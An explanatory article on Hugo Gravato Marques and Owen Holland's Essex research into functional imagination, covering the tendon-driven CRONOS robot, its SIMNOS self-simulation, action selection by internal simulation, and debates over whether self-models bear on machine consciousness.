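# Hugo Gravato Marques on functional imagination and machine consciousness

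## CRONOS and the control of a human-like robot, 2004 to 2007

Hugo Gravato Marques is a roboticist who worked at the University of Essex in the 2000s on robots that try out an action in a simulation of their own body before they move. Marques and Owen Holland, who led the research there, called this ability functional imagination. It lets an embodied agent predict the sensory consequences of its behaviour and act better as a result. The two also asked whether a robot with this ability is any closer to being conscious.

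Marques was one of Holland's doctoral students. A profile on the website of Raúl Arrabales, who writes on machine consciousness, lists Marques's interests as imagination, consciousness, cognition, action selection (how an agent settles on what to do next), philosophy and the history of art. Marques received the doctorate in 2010 for a thesis on "Architectures for Embodied Imagination", according to the Portuguese research register Ciência Vitae. The work is of interest because it took a philosophical idea into a laboratory. Some philosophers and neuroscientists had argued that consciousness depends on a model of the self. Essex had a robot with bones, tendons and motors that was so hard to control that a model of its own body looked useful just for moving an arm.

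### Internal models and machine consciousness

Someone who lifts an almost empty milk carton, expecting it to be full, will usually jerk it into the air. The brain set the force of the lift beforehand, from a wrong prediction of the weight. Researchers explain such predictions by an internal model, a structure inside an agent that represents its body or surroundings and that the agent can run to make predictions. The part that represents the agent itself is the self-model, which here would cover the arm, its weight and its strength. A forward model is a function *f* that takes a state *s* (hand round the carton, elbow bent) and a motor command *u* (pull this hard) and predicts the next state, *f*(*s*, *u*).

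The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism could behave intelligently by carrying in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions. Holland took this up in *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007) and proposed building it from two models, one of the agent and one of the world, whose interaction would represent a possible action. The roboticist Winfield, in *Robots with Internal Models*, describes the same arrangement as a simulator embedded in a robot that models both the robot and its environment.

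Machine consciousness is the field that models aspects of consciousness in machines or tries to build conscious ones. These are very different aims, and David Gamez, another of Holland's doctoral students, divided them further in *Progress in machine consciousness* (Gamez, 2007). He wrote that some researchers want machines that behave outwardly as conscious people do. Others model mental abilities that go with consciousness, such as imagination or emotion, or copy an architecture that somebody believes causes or accompanies consciousness in humans. A few want machines with phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience rather than the functions that accompany it. Modelling consciousness successfully does not produce subjective experience, and Gamez pointed out that a computer can likewise model the price of gold without containing any gold.

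### The CRONOS project

Holland's project was concerned with experience as well as modelling. Industrial Robot's *Ground-breaking research to develop “conscious” robot* (2004) announced it as a three-year collaboration between Essex, where Holland would lead the work and build the robot, and the University of Bristol, where the psychologist Tom Troscianko would develop the visual parts of the robot's "brain". The Adventure Fund of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, provided £493,290. The fund was for risky research and chose 13 projects from almost 700 applications. Holland told the journal that there was "quite a high risk of failure", but that the work would teach them something about human-like vision whether or not they detected any consciousness.

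The project's formal title was "Machine consciousness through internal modelling" (Conscious Robots, 2007), but it was generally known as CRONOS, after the robot. The later European project ECCEROBOT expands the name as "Conscious Robot (Or Near Offer) System", a joke on the phrase British sellers use in classified advertisements.

The 2004 announcement already included a plan to place the robot in a complex environment where it would have to imagine itself trying various actions before choosing the best. So the general idea of imagined action was part of Holland's project from the start, well before Marques's papers on functional imagination.

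Holland gave one reason for a project on consciousness to spend its money on motors and control in a talk with Rod Goodman, *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*. The animals that people suspect of being conscious tend to be the intelligent ones. By analogy with engineering, where the most intelligent controllers adapt and predict with a model, something in the structure of such a controller might enable a system to be conscious. The talk presented this only as a possibility. To pursue it, the Essex group needed to build a body hard enough to control that a predictive model would be useful.

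### A body copied from the human one

Holland and Rob Knight, who built the robot, explain the choice of that body in *The Anthropomimetic Principle* (2006). About 70 large humanoid projects were then under way worldwide, and nearly all of them put conventional engineering inside a human outline. Holland and Knight wanted a robot that could form the kind of self-model that might support consciousness. Such a model would include the robot's body and how to control it, so they had to decide what sort of body to give it. Human consciousness is the only kind anyone has reliable information about, so they chose a human-like body "for want of any better information". They called the result an anthropomimetic robot, meaning one that copies the human body's bones, joints, muscles and tendons as well as its outer shape.

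This argument for copying the one known example is weak because it leaves open which features matter, and Holland and Knight made little claim that it was strong. In practice they left a good deal out of CRONOS, including legs. It had a single central eye, because one eye makes visual processing much simpler. Its neck had four long vertebrae instead of seven short ones, partly to leave room for the motors and partly so that the head could crane round an object that the hand was too clumsy to turn over.

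They did faithfully copy the way muscles work. A muscle can pull but cannot push, so most joints need opposing muscles. When both pull, the joint moves until their forces and the load balance, then rests at that position, called the set point. How firmly it rests there depends on the tension and elasticity of the muscles. A conventional robot arm instead has a stiff motor at each joint, which drives the joint to an angle and holds it there almost regardless of what the hand is carrying.

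Knight and Holland made the robot's muscles from electric screwdriver motors. Each motor wound kite line onto a 10 mm spindle, and the line pulled on a length of rubber shock cord, the material used in bungee ropes. The rubber gave the robot compliance, the tendency of a joint or actuator to give way elastically under force. A standard motor produced more than 520 newtons of tension, about the weight of a 53 kg person. The bones were made of a plastic that softens at 60 degrees Celsius, so Knight could mould them by hand around metal joints and tendon anchors.

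Compliance spread every disturbance through the robot's whole structure. Holland and Knight reported that pushing the arm down made the elbow flex, the shoulder move, and the spine bend and twist. When the robot drove a single motor, even jerkily, its whole body appeared to move fluidly, and everyone who watched found the movement natural. Holland and Knight called this "passive coordination" because no program was coordinating the movement.

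The robot's natural-looking movement came with a serious control problem. Holland and Knight repeated one movement with the same commands but with a weight in the robot's hand. It looked just as natural, but it followed a different path and finished in a different place, so the commands had to change with the load. The eye added to the problem because it sat at the far end of this swaying structure and, like a human eye, had a small region of sharp vision that needed accurate pointing. They concluded that reacting to errors would probably not be enough and that almost any movement would need feedforward compensation, which they called "a somewhat daunting prospect". The controller would have to anticipate the effect of a load and cancel it in advance.

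The number of actuators added to the difficulty. In 2006 Holland and Knight listed 28 powered degrees of freedom for the robot with one arm, 14 of them in the arm and hand. A second arm brings the total to 42, the figure given in *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination* (Marques, Knight and colleagues, 2008). A degree of freedom normally means one independent way of moving, but the 2006 list counts actuators, so the motor that pulls the neck to the left and the motor that pulls it to the right have separate entries. Forty-two is therefore better read as the number of actuators a controller had to command at once.

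ECCEROBOT calls CRONOS the first anthropomimetic torso. The Science Museum Group's *CRONOS/ECCE1, the first anthropomimetic robot* makes the same claim in its title, but its description more cautiously calls CRONOS "one of the first" robots with a human-like body structure. The museum dates the robot to 2005 and credits Holland with the conception and Knight with the construction.

### SIMNOS, the simulated robot

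The group also built SIMNOS, a physics-based simulation of CRONOS and its surroundings, to test Holland's ideas about internal models and consciousness and to speed up the development of controllers. Gamez (2008), in *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, credits both the physical and the simulated robot to Holland, Knight and Richard Newcombe. Marques belonged to the same laboratory but was not one of the builders.

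SIMNOS had to move correctly under force, so its makers copied the robot's dynamics as well as its geometry. They gave each component a suitable size and mass. They modelled the bones as cylinders with the same dimensions and mass distribution as the originals, and the elastic muscles as springs attached at matching points on the skeleton. They then added enough damping to reproduce the way the real robot overshot slightly and swung before settling. A commercial physics engine, of the kind computer games use to simulate collisions and falling objects, calculated the motion.

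SIMNOS had 41 muscles and output 25 joint angles. Because there were more muscles than angles, many combinations of muscle tension could hold the same posture, and a controller had to choose one. At every time step, the simulation supplied the length and control values of each muscle, 164 numbers in all.

The simulation also had to run fast enough to predict events before they happened. To test its speed, the builders gave every muscle random settings and dropped a new ball onto the robot's table at each of 3,000 time steps, so that the balls hit the robot, the furniture and one another. An ordinary personal computer could run the simulation in real time with 300 objects in the scene, as long as each step covered more than a fiftieth of a second.

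SIMNOS could only be as accurate as the description its builders gave the physics engine, which used cylinders for bones and damping chosen to match what they saw. Gamez's claim that the reliance on physics "guarantees accuracy at all scales" is therefore too generous. He also wrote, more plausibly, that SIMNOS showed the same fluid, load-sharing movement as CRONOS and posed comparable control problems. That made it a reasonable place to try out controllers, though a command that worked in SIMNOS might still miss its target on the real arm.

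### Holding an arm still

In 2007, Marques, Newcombe and Holland used the SIMNOS simulation to test whether simple methods could hold the robot's arm in a posture when the load on it changed. They called this a preliminary investigation. A simulation suits such a test because the experimenter can change the load at will without breaking the robot. The hand of the first physical prototype had occasionally broken under load.

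They began with two simple feedforward methods, which send the muscles a command worked out in advance and do not correct it using sensory feedback. For each method, they examined how a change of load affected the arm at first (the transient effect) and after it had settled (the steady-state effect). One would expect an elastic arm to have trouble with both, because a heavier load stretches the springs until the forces balance at a different posture, and the arm bounces on the way there.

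Next they added a feedback controller, which compares the arm's actual position with the intended one and adjusts the command to reduce the difference. This reduced the steady-state effects considerably, but the arm still oscillated after a change of load. That would be expected from the mechanics, because feedback can act only once an error exists, and each correction pulls on springs that are already oscillating.

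The three researchers got the best result by keeping the feedback controller and adding a feedforward element that limited the velocity of the movement. The simulated arm could then change posture smoothly and with reasonable accuracy under constant load.

That last condition is a severe limitation for a robot meant to handle objects, because the load changes mid-action when the robot picks something up, puts it down or knocks it over. The study did not test a predictive model, so it cannot show that one is necessary, and a robot that moved slowly and held nothing new might not need one. But it did show where simple methods fell short, which was where Holland and Knight had expected. A controller that could predict a load's effect on the arm could prepare for it before the arm sagged and swung.

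A forward model holds that knowledge, but it predicts the result of a given command, while a controller has to find a command that produces the desired result. Working backwards from the result is hard with 42 actuators and elastic links between them. It is easier to run the model forwards many times, proposing a command *u*, computing *f*(*s*, *u*), comparing the outcome with the goal, and then trying another command. SIMNOS could serve as *f* because it already included the body and could also include the table and the objects on it. It would still need a fair estimate of an object's weight, or its predictions would be wrong in the same way as those of the person with the milk carton.

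The grant ran out before the group could do much of this. In the review, which went to press shortly before the project ended in July 2007, Gamez reported that the robot and the simulation were complete but the experiments still had to be set up. Holland later told the journalist Evans-Pughe, in *I think, therefore…* (2009), that most of the time had gone on infrastructure: the robot, the internal model, and a way for the robot to look at the world, put things into the model and make decisions with it. They had only just reached that stage a year after the project's official end. No conscious machine had emerged, but Holland was still continuing the imagination work, with Marques as the doctoral student on it.

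## Functional imagination: the architecture and the robot experiment, 2008 to 2009

By 2008 the Essex group had an exact definition of functional imagination and a general design for it. In *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, Marques, Holland and Newcombe (2008) defined it as the mechanism that allows an artificial embodied agent to simulate its own behaviours, predict their consequences in sensory terms and gain some behavioural benefit from doing so. They explained this benefit as "an increase in reward or utility achieved by using internal simulation" (quoted in Rockel, 2015, *Probabilistic Online Prediction of Robot Action Results based on Physics Simulation*).

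The definition is testable because it requires a benefit. A robot that ran elaborate simulations but did no better than it would have without them would not have functional imagination. The definition also requires a body and senses, which excludes a chess program, since it predicts no sensations even though it gains a great deal from searching through future moves. At a Nokia workshop on machine consciousness the same year, Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008), in *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*, described functional imagination more loosely as "purposeful manipulation of information that is not directly available to the senses". That description would include the chess program, so the stricter definition is more useful.

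### Craik, Hesslow and Grush

The oldest idea behind the definition is Craik's small-scale model of the world. Craik's hypothesis, as Rockel quotes it, was that "thought models, or parallels, reality". The model had to work in the same way as the thing it stood for, but it did not have to look like it. One of Craik's examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers.

Craik left open how an imagined action could lead to an imagined sensation. In 2002 the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow proposed that the brain can begin an action without moving the muscles, and can activate its sensory areas without input from the eyes or hands. Learned associations connect the two. Beginning to reach for a cup sets off some of the sensory activity that usually follows a reach, this prompts the next action, and the chain can continue without outside input. Hesslow called the connecting step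 anticipation and thought that associations were enough to explain it, without any internal model. The Essex group adopted Hesslow's idea but included an internal model. In the workshop paper, Marques and colleagues wrote that imagined motor actions must feed a suitable forward model, whose output must then activate the sensory areas.

That is closer to the philosopher Rick Grush, whose 2004 theory gives the brain "emulators". An emulator is a forward model that runs alongside the body during a real movement and can also run alone, in which case it produces imagery. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* names choosing between motor plans, by assessing the outcome of each, as an immediate use for such imagery. It also describes a use during perception, in a procedure called a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next state, compares the prediction with what the sensors report,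 and settles somewhere between them:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

In the simplest case *K* is a number between 0 and 1, higher when the sensors are more trustworthy. The Essex robot used its model for the first purpose, choosing a plan. The second purpose would have suited a robot whose arm seldom ended up exactly where the commands should have put it, but the workshop paper does not describe using the model that way.

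### The five components

In the framework paper, Marques and colleagues identified five components of an architecture for functional imagination and claimed that they "may be both necessary and sufficient". They did not name the components in the abstract, and the full text is not publicly available in the University of Sussex repository. The list below is a reconstruction from the definition and the description of the robot experiment. Marques and colleagues may well have divided the functions among the components differently.

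1. A source of candidate actions.
2. A forward model of the body and its surroundings.
3. A means of turning the predicted outcome into something like sensory input.
4. An evaluator, which compares that input with a goal.
5. A selector, which holds back movement during the simulation and then releases the chosen action.

Marques and Holland's longer treatment, *Architectures for Functional Imagination*, appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2009 and drew on work with both CRONOS and SIMNOS. The plural in the title matches the group's stated method of designing and building a variety of architectures to understand functional imagination. Winfield cites the paper for a robot that tries out alternative sequences of motor actions in simulation, finds the one that best achieves a goal such as picking up an object, and only then moves. Feedback from the real movement might then be used to calibrate the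 model.

Searching through sequences of actions is much harder than searching through single actions. The robot has to apply the forward model repeatedly, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next command. The number of possible sequences also multiplies at every step, so ten options at each of five steps give 100,000 sequences.

### One cycle, step by step

For a single action, the cycle begins with the present state *s*, which covers the posture of the robot and the position of the objects in front of it. The source of actions proposes a candidate *aᵢ*. The selector keeps the command from the motors and sends it to the forward model instead, which computes a predicted state *f*(*s*, *aᵢ*). A graphics program *g* draws that state as the robot's eye would see it. The evaluator *V* gives the picture a score. The simulation then goes back to *s* for the next candidate, and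 when the candidates run out the selector picks

*a*\* = the *aᵢ* with the highest value of *V*(*g*(*f*(*s*, *aᵢ*)))

and sends it to the real motors.

Suppose the goal is to topple a bottle, and *V* is the angle at which the bottle leans in the predicted picture, divided by 90 degrees. The scores here are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted picture | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short swing | The hand stops before the bottle, which stays upright | 0.0 |
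| Low push | The bottle slides and leans by 18 degrees | 0.2 |
| High swing | The bottle lies flat | 1.0 |

The robot would choose the high swing before moving at all. It could also save time by setting a threshold of, say, 0.8 and stopping at the first candidate to reach it. The workshop paper seems closer to this second method, since CRONOS executed an action once it had found a "suitable" one. The difference hardly matters for toppling a bottle, but it might for picking one up, because a grasp that only just works in simulation is likely to fail with the real bottle.

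Drawing a picture of the imagined scene lets the robot judge imagined and real scenes with the same visual system, although the physics engine already has the bottle's angle as a number. The robot needs only one test for "the bottle has fallen", and it can repeat that test after the real movement to check whether the prediction came true. Marques and colleagues also had a theoretical motive, noting that humans, and some animals, appear to use the same sensory and motor machinery for imagining as for perceiving and acting, which would explain why the two feel alike.

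### Tests in simulation and on CRONOS

The framework paper describes a typical test with nested robot models, in which one simulated robot takes the place of the physical robot and a second simulation inside it serves as its internal model. Rockel identifies the simulator as SIMNOS. This is a sensible way to begin, because the experimenter can check whether the cycle of proposing, predicting and choosing works before having to deal with slipping tendons or bad camera images, and a failed trial breaks nothing. But the inner and outer robots run on the same physics engine, so the internal model can be almost perfect, which no model of a real robot is. Marques and colleagues gave no trial counts or success rates for these tests in the abstract.

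In the test on the physical robot, CRONOS had to knock down an object standing on a table. It tried possible actions in SIMNOS, used its sensory system to evaluate the rendered results, and physically carried out an action only once it had found a suitable one. Marques and colleagues claimed to have successfully implemented functional imagination on a robot whose structural complexity approached a human's. In August 2008, the group also presented the work in a one-page abstract, "Towards mental life as it could be: a robot with imagination", at the International Society for Artificial Life's *11th International Conference on the Simulation and Synthesis of Living Systems*.

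The workshop paper shows that the whole chain ran on a real and very awkward robot, which was an achievement given the state of the project a year earlier. But it doesn't report the number of trials, the success rate or how many actions the robot simulated before it moved, so it gives little evidence of how well the chain ran.

The task also required little precision, since a hand can miss its intended path by several centimetres and still knock something over. The robot did not have to lift anything, so its arm avoided the change of load that the simpler controllers had failed to handle in 2007. The task was a reasonable choice for a first demonstration, but it tested the accuracy of SIMNOS less strictly than picking up the same object would have.

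The workshop paper also doesn't show the behavioural benefit that the group's own definition calls for, because it reports no comparison with a similar robot that does not simulate. Later researchers made this comparison on other machines. Rockel gave the name "functional imagination" to a prediction method for the PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot that worked as a waiter in a mock restaurant. One problem was whether a mug would topple off the robot's tray at a given speed and acceleration. In three sets of experiments, Rockel found that adding physics-based prediction made the robot's planning more robust and efficient.

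Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports a similar comparison with small mobile robots. One robot had to get down a corridor where five others were moving. When it simulated its next actions instead of just reacting, the chance of another robot coming inside its safety distance fell to zero, but its route was slightly longer. These results support the general method but cannot show how much CRONOS gained from it.

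### Faults that resemble illness

Marques and colleagues also argued in the framework paper that malfunctions in such an architecture may produce effects that resemble certain human pathologies. They did not name these pathologies in the abstract, but the reconstructed architecture suggests some candidates. If the selector failed to hold back movement, the robot would act out whatever it was imagining, much as people with REM sleep behaviour disorder act out their dreams when the normal paralysis of dreaming sleep fails. If the robot mistook simulated images for images from its camera, it would respond to objects that were not there, which resembles a hallucination.

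Resemblances like these are weak evidence that the brain is built the same way, because almost any system with a gate between planning and moving will carry out its plans if the gate fails to close. A better test would be to predict which symptoms should occur together, then look for patients who have them. In this architecture, imagined and real scenes pass through the same visual system, so damage there should impair the judgement of both. Damage to the forward model should impair imagination but not ordinary sight.

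### Extending the architecture to memory

In 2009 Holland and Marques turned their attention from imagining the future to remembering the past. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term episodic memory in 1972 for the recollection of particular events with a time and a place. Remembering one's graduation is episodic, while knowing what a graduation is belongs to semantic memory. McLelland, Schacter and Addis, in *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future*, treat episodic memory as a constructive process, in which the brain rebuilds an event from parts rather than replaying a recording. On this view, remembering has much in common with imagining.

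Holland and Marques (2009), in the six-page symposium paper *Functional embodied imagination and episodic memory*, considered how their architectures might be extended to provide a form of episodic memory, but did not report a working system. The obvious way to do this (again a reconstruction) is to set the simulator to a stored description of an earlier scene instead of the present one. The robot would then simulate the action it took at the time and render the result. It would need to store only a short list of objects, positions and commands, and the physics engine would fill in the rest.

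A memory of this sort would also make mistakes comparable to those of human memory. If the robot had not stored how the bottle fell, the simulator would generate a plausible fall, and the robot could not tell it from the real one. The robot would also need a separate record of when and where the episode took place, because the same run of SIMNOS could be a memory, a plan or a fantasy.

Others have since pursued the combination. *Prospection in cognition* (2015) argues that robots should have a joint memory of events and skills because simulating the future requires both perceptual and motor imagery. In *Synthesizing the temporal self*, Prescott and Dominey (2024) review robot models of episodic and autobiographical memory, including generative models that can capture whole scenes.

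### Are the five components necessary and sufficient?

The claim of sufficiency looks doubtful, at least for the reconstructed five, because a working robot needs several other things. Someone or something has to set the simulator to match the real scene. Winfield uses an object tracker for this, which follows the things around the robot and works out where the robot is in relation to them. The simulator must also reset to exactly the same state after each run, or the second candidate action will start with the bottle already on its side. *Thinking as the control of imagination* (2009) adds inhibition, the monitoring of progress and working memory once an agent has to choose among several actions. The reconstructed list includes inhibition, as part of the selector, but not the other two, and a robot can hardly compare the scores of ten swings without remembering them. Marques and colleagues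 could reply that any capable robot has memory and perception, so they need no separate mention. That may be right, but then the five are sufficient only for a robot that already has nearly everything else.

The largest difficulty is deciding which actions to simulate. If each of the 41 muscles in SIMNOS could only be on or off, there would be 2⁴¹ combinations, or about 2.2 trillion, even ignoring timing. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* describes a much simpler two-dimensional simulator that tests about 30 actions every half second. Even at that speed, trying every combination would take more than 1,100 years. Physics-based models of human-like robots are far slower. Winfield reports that the model of a successor to CRONOS ran at about a quarter of real time, so simulating 30 candidate movements of two seconds each would take four minutes. The robot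 therefore has to start with a short list of promising actions, and the person or process that draws up the list makes much of the choice before the simulation begins.

Whether functional imagination requires sensory prediction depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The simulator in Winfield's robots directly calculates how far the robot would move and whether it would hit anything, without rendering a scene, and the evaluator uses those results. In one of Winfield's worked examples, a robot has a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead. The simulation marks moving left and moving straight on as collisions, and the ordinary controller picks between the remaining options, moving right or standing still. The robot benefits from looking ahead without predicting anything in sensory terms. One can say that it lacks functional imagination for that reason, but this makes sensory prediction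 necessary only by definition.

### When the model is wrong

A robot that relies on its model will carry out a bad action as readily as a good one. If the real bottle is heavier at the base than the simulated one, the high swing that scored 1.0 may only rock it. Winfield describes a real case in which two robots approached each other, each simulating its next moves on the assumption that the other would continue as it was. In four runs out of five they passed smoothly. In the fifth, both turned into each other's path at the same moment and dodged back and forth, like people meeting in a corridor, before getting past.

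Those robots recovered, probably because they went on predicting as they moved. A robot that does all its simulating beforehand can't correct a fast swing of the arm in this way. One remedy is to simulate each candidate action several times, with different guesses about what the robot does not know. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the high swing scores 1.0 for a light bottle, 1.0 for a medium one and 0.1 for a heavy one, while a slow push near the top scores 0.9 for all three. The swing averages 0.7 and the push 0.9, so the robot should push. This triples the simulation time, and it helps only with uncertainties that someone has included. If SIMNOS had the wrong stiffness for a shoulder muscle, every run would share the error.

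### Hand-built and learned models

The Essex group wrote CRONOS's knowledge of its own body into SIMNOS by hand, and this model would not change by itself when a cord wore out or a finger broke. Winfield describes an alternative that Josh Bongard and colleagues had reported in 2006, a four-legged, starfish-like robot that worked out the shape of its own body with the help of internal simulation. When it was damaged, it learned its new shape and found a new way to move. Its model covered only its body, whereas SIMNOS could also include the table and the bottle.

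Hand-built simulation needs very little data. Gan (2025), in *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that recognises chairs by dropping a simulated person onto a simulated object and checking whether the person ends up sitting. It reached 97% accuracy after training on 30 examples. Neural networks that judged by appearance stayed below 90% on the same test, although one had trained on nearly 10,000 examples. But engineers had to define sitting for the simulation system. It cannot discover a feature that nobody thought of, and most of what it contains is useless for any other task.

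In 2026, roboticists usually use the term "world model" for a neural network that has learned to make predictions from data. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. To choose a movement, it predicts the results of many candidate commands and selects the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. The Essex work used the same cycle, but with *f* built instead of learned. V-JEPA 2 has no rendering step because it compares predictions and goals in a compressed numerical form, which is consistent with Craik's view that a model need not look like its object.

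A learned model can capture details that no engineer would think to measure, such as the way a particular cloth folds. It is harder to inspect when it fails, and it may be unreliable in situations unlike its training data, where a physics engine would still apply the laws of motion. The two approaches can also be combined. Gan suggests using a neural network to narrow down the possibilities for object recognition, so that the computationally demanding simulation has to test only a few. A neural network could similarly help select the short list of actions for a robot with 41 muscles.

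## What the internal model was said to imply for consciousness

Marques presented the robot experiment at the Nokia workshop in Helsinki in August 2008. A programme posted that June, Conscious Robots' *13th Finnish Artificial Intelligence Conference (STeP 2008)* (2008), lists the talk as "Imagination in an anthropomimetic robot". In the proceedings, the title ends with the question "one step closer to machine consciousness?" Marques and colleagues reached a cautious answer in five steps.

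1. Thomas Metzinger and Antonio Damasio have drawn attention to a possible role for the self-model in consciousness.
2. A self-model can also be useful to the agent that has it.
3. The self-model at the core of consciousness may have begun to evolve because of one of those uses.
4. Choosing actions by imagining their results is a plausible candidate for that use.
5. CRONOS now chooses an action in this way, with SIMNOS as its self-model.

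They concluded that it "may now be possible" to use the robot to study how its self-model could develop further, in directions relevant to machine consciousness. They claimed success only in building a working model of functional imagination, and did not call the robot even slightly conscious.

This modest conclusion is hard to dispute, because anyone can study a robot's self-model whether or not self-models have anything to do with experience. The link to consciousness is controversial, and the wording about it shifts a little. Marques and colleagues first wrote of the "possible role" of the self-model, but in the next sentence they wrote of "the self-model at the core of consciousness" as though that role were settled.

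### Metzinger and Damasio on the self

The philosopher Metzinger holds that the brain has a self-model, but that nobody has a self in the sense of a thing inside the head. He calls this model "transparent" because the person cannot recognise it as a model and so feels like someone. In *The subjectivity of subjective experience*, he traced the subjectivity of experience to a further representation, which shows the self in relation to an object, such as a cup it is looking at.

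The neuroscientist Damasio bases his theory of consciousness on the living body. According to Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance's summary in *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, a basic "core consciousness" emerges once an organism can detect that a stimulus has changed the state of its body. The brain must therefore represent the object, the self and the object's effect on the self.

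This would appeal to a roboticist because SIMNOS contained a robot and a bottle, and the physics engine calculated how each affected the other.

The best evidence for the link comes from people whose experience of their bodies does not match the bodies they have. In *Computation, cognition, and control*, a talk from around the start of the CRONOS grant, Holland cited a patient who was born without arms but had felt phantom arms from an early age. That experience must have come from the brain's model of the body, since the patient had never had arms to feel. The case supports the view that a self-model shapes what people experience, but it doesn't show that having a self-model is enough to experience anything. There is good reason to doubt that it is enough, because the brain also predicts the results of muscle commands during walking, and people rarely notice those predictions.

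SIMNOS also did not model the regulation of a living body, which both theories emphasise. Damasio's self depends on the internal state of a living body, and Metzinger described the self-model as "functionally rooted in elementary bioregulatory processes", the processes that keep an organism alive. SIMNOS represented bones, muscles and posture, so a simulated bottle could push the simulated arm aside, but the collision would not be good or bad for the robot.

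Holland could reply that a robot has needs of its own, such as keeping its battery charged and its motors cool. His theory also starts from an agent with a mission that the world can help or hinder. An engineer could add these needs and the mission to the model, but they would have to affect the robot's decisions. A battery reading that doesn't affect them is no closer to hunger than a fuel gauge reading is.

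### Whether the self-model evolved for imagination

The evolutionary steps rest on an idea Holland took from the biologist Richard Dawkins. In 1976, Dawkins suggested that an animal able to simulate the future has an advantage over one that can only learn by trial and error. He also suggested that consciousness may arise when the brain's simulation becomes so complete that it includes a model of itself. Holland proposed that the simulation instead include "a model of the whole machine", including the body.

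Imagination is a plausible origin for such a model, but movement control is a strong alternative. As Holland described in the same talk, feedback from the body arrives too late to guide a fast movement, so the brain predicts what the movement should feel like and corrects it early. An animal needs this ability just to run or catch prey, so a body model could have evolved for movement long before any animal used it to compare plans. Marques and colleagues claimed only that imagination was a plausible origin, and they offered no evidence for preferring it.

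Even if they are right about the self-model's origin, it tells us little about consciousness. Feathers may have begun as insulation, but insulating an animal doesn't bring it closer to flight. The self-model might likewise have begun as a planning aid and become conscious only after much else had changed. The best defence of the approach is that researchers have to start somewhere, and a self-model with a practical use is easier to test than one built only to illustrate a theory.

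### Holland's route to machine consciousness

Holland had made much bolder claims before Marques's papers. In *Robots with internal models: A route to machine consciousness?*, Holland and Goodman (2003) wrote, "We would like to build a conscious machine." They were engineers and admitted to "considerable ignorance" of consciousness studies, but they hoped their knowledge of control systems would partly make up for it.

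Holland and Goodman's experiments were much simpler than CRONOS. Gamez describes a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled laboratory robot, that followed walls and avoided obstacles. As it moved, a program grouped its sensor readings and motor commands into a few recurring combinations. The robot could store a long journey as a list of these combinations, with the number of times each occurred, and the researchers could plot the list as a map. The resulting model could control the robot, cope with incomplete data and detect when something was out of place. Holland and Goodman did not claim that this robot was conscious.

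Holland and Goodman conjectured that a more capable robot in a more demanding environment would have to split its single model into a model of the world and a model of the self. They speculated in their talk that this self-model "will turn out to be a conscious entity".

In *Computation, cognition, and control*, Holland argued that it makes sense to model the body and the world separately and let the two models interact, because the body is always present and changes slowly, while the world is full of unfamiliar objects that come and go. He then proposed that in humans "it is the internal agent model that is conscious, not the agent itself". On this hypothesis, the contents of consciousness are the changes that the model undergoes as it runs and as the brain updates it. The model attributes the body's movements to its own agency even though it does not control the body, which would explain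 why people feel that they consciously direct actions that other processes have produced.

The hypothesis accounts well for the feeling of being in charge, but it doesn't explain why this model should experience anything when the brain's other models do not. Holland also had no test for experience. When the talk turned to how anyone would know whether the robot was conscious, the answer given was "I don't know", followed by two lists of criteria, five from the engineer Igor Aleksander and eleven from Metzinger. Aleksander's five include imagination, and Metzinger's eleven include "offline activation", the ability to run a representation without current input. SIMNOS clearly had this ability, but it is much less clear that it met other criteria, such as making its contents available to the whole system at once.

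Holland ended with Metzinger's warning against the entire project. Metzinger argued that no system can consciously suffer without a self-model that is available throughout the system, and that suffering begins with such models. He concluded that researchers should not even risk creating one artificially. If Holland's hypothesis were right, a successful robot's self-model would be the part that suffered.

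Holland was more careful in later texts. *Could We Build a Conscious Robot?* (2006) suggested only that a self-model "may well support some consciousness-related phenomena". *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007) proposed that the internal model of the agent might be transparent in Metzinger's sense and so "might offer a useful analogue of a conscious entity".

Marques did not co-write any of these texts. The claims about consciousness published under Marques's name are those in the workshop paper, which Holland co-wrote. When Holland and Marques considered extending the work to episodic memory, their abstract did not mention consciousness. That doesn't mean Marques rejected Holland's hypothesis, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to Marques.

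### From modelling a function to producing experience

Gamez's division of machine consciousness into four kinds of research helps to show how far the Essex work got.

| What the researchers try to build | What the Essex robot offered |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that goes with consciousness in humans | Very little: it knocked over an object |
| Mental abilities that go with consciousness | Functional imagination |
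| An architecture that may cause or accompany consciousness | A self-model interacting with a world model, if Metzinger and Damasio are right |
| Phenomenal consciousness | No evidence |

Each kind can exist without the others. A program can model fear without feeling it, and a system made of living neurons might feel something without having any human-like ability. So success with imagination doesn't establish experience without a further argument connecting the two. Gamez placed the whole CRONOS project in the last three rows. But the review also put Holland's claim that internal models may be "a cause or correlate" of human consciousness in the last row, although it belongs in the row above by Gamez's own definitions. Readers of the workshop paper's title will probably confuse the two categories as well, since even a careful classifier can.

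Geraint Rees, a neuroscientist at University College London, raised the same problem in an interview with Evans-Pughe. He said that supercomputers simulate the weather in great detail, but nobody thinks there is weather inside them, and he asked why a computer running a model of consciousness would be conscious.

The best reply is that simulating some processes reproduces them. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm is not wet, and the plan that CRONOS formed in SIMNOS was a real plan that moved a real arm. The right program might therefore be conscious if consciousness resembles calculation, but not if it resembles rain. Gamez made a related point against the philosopher John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols can never amount to understanding. Gamez replied that brains and computers are both physical systems, and that until someone explains how the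 brain produces consciousness, nobody can say that a computer lacks the relevant physical property. This leaves open the possibility of a conscious computer, which Rees did not rule out either, but it gives no reason to think that CRONOS was conscious.

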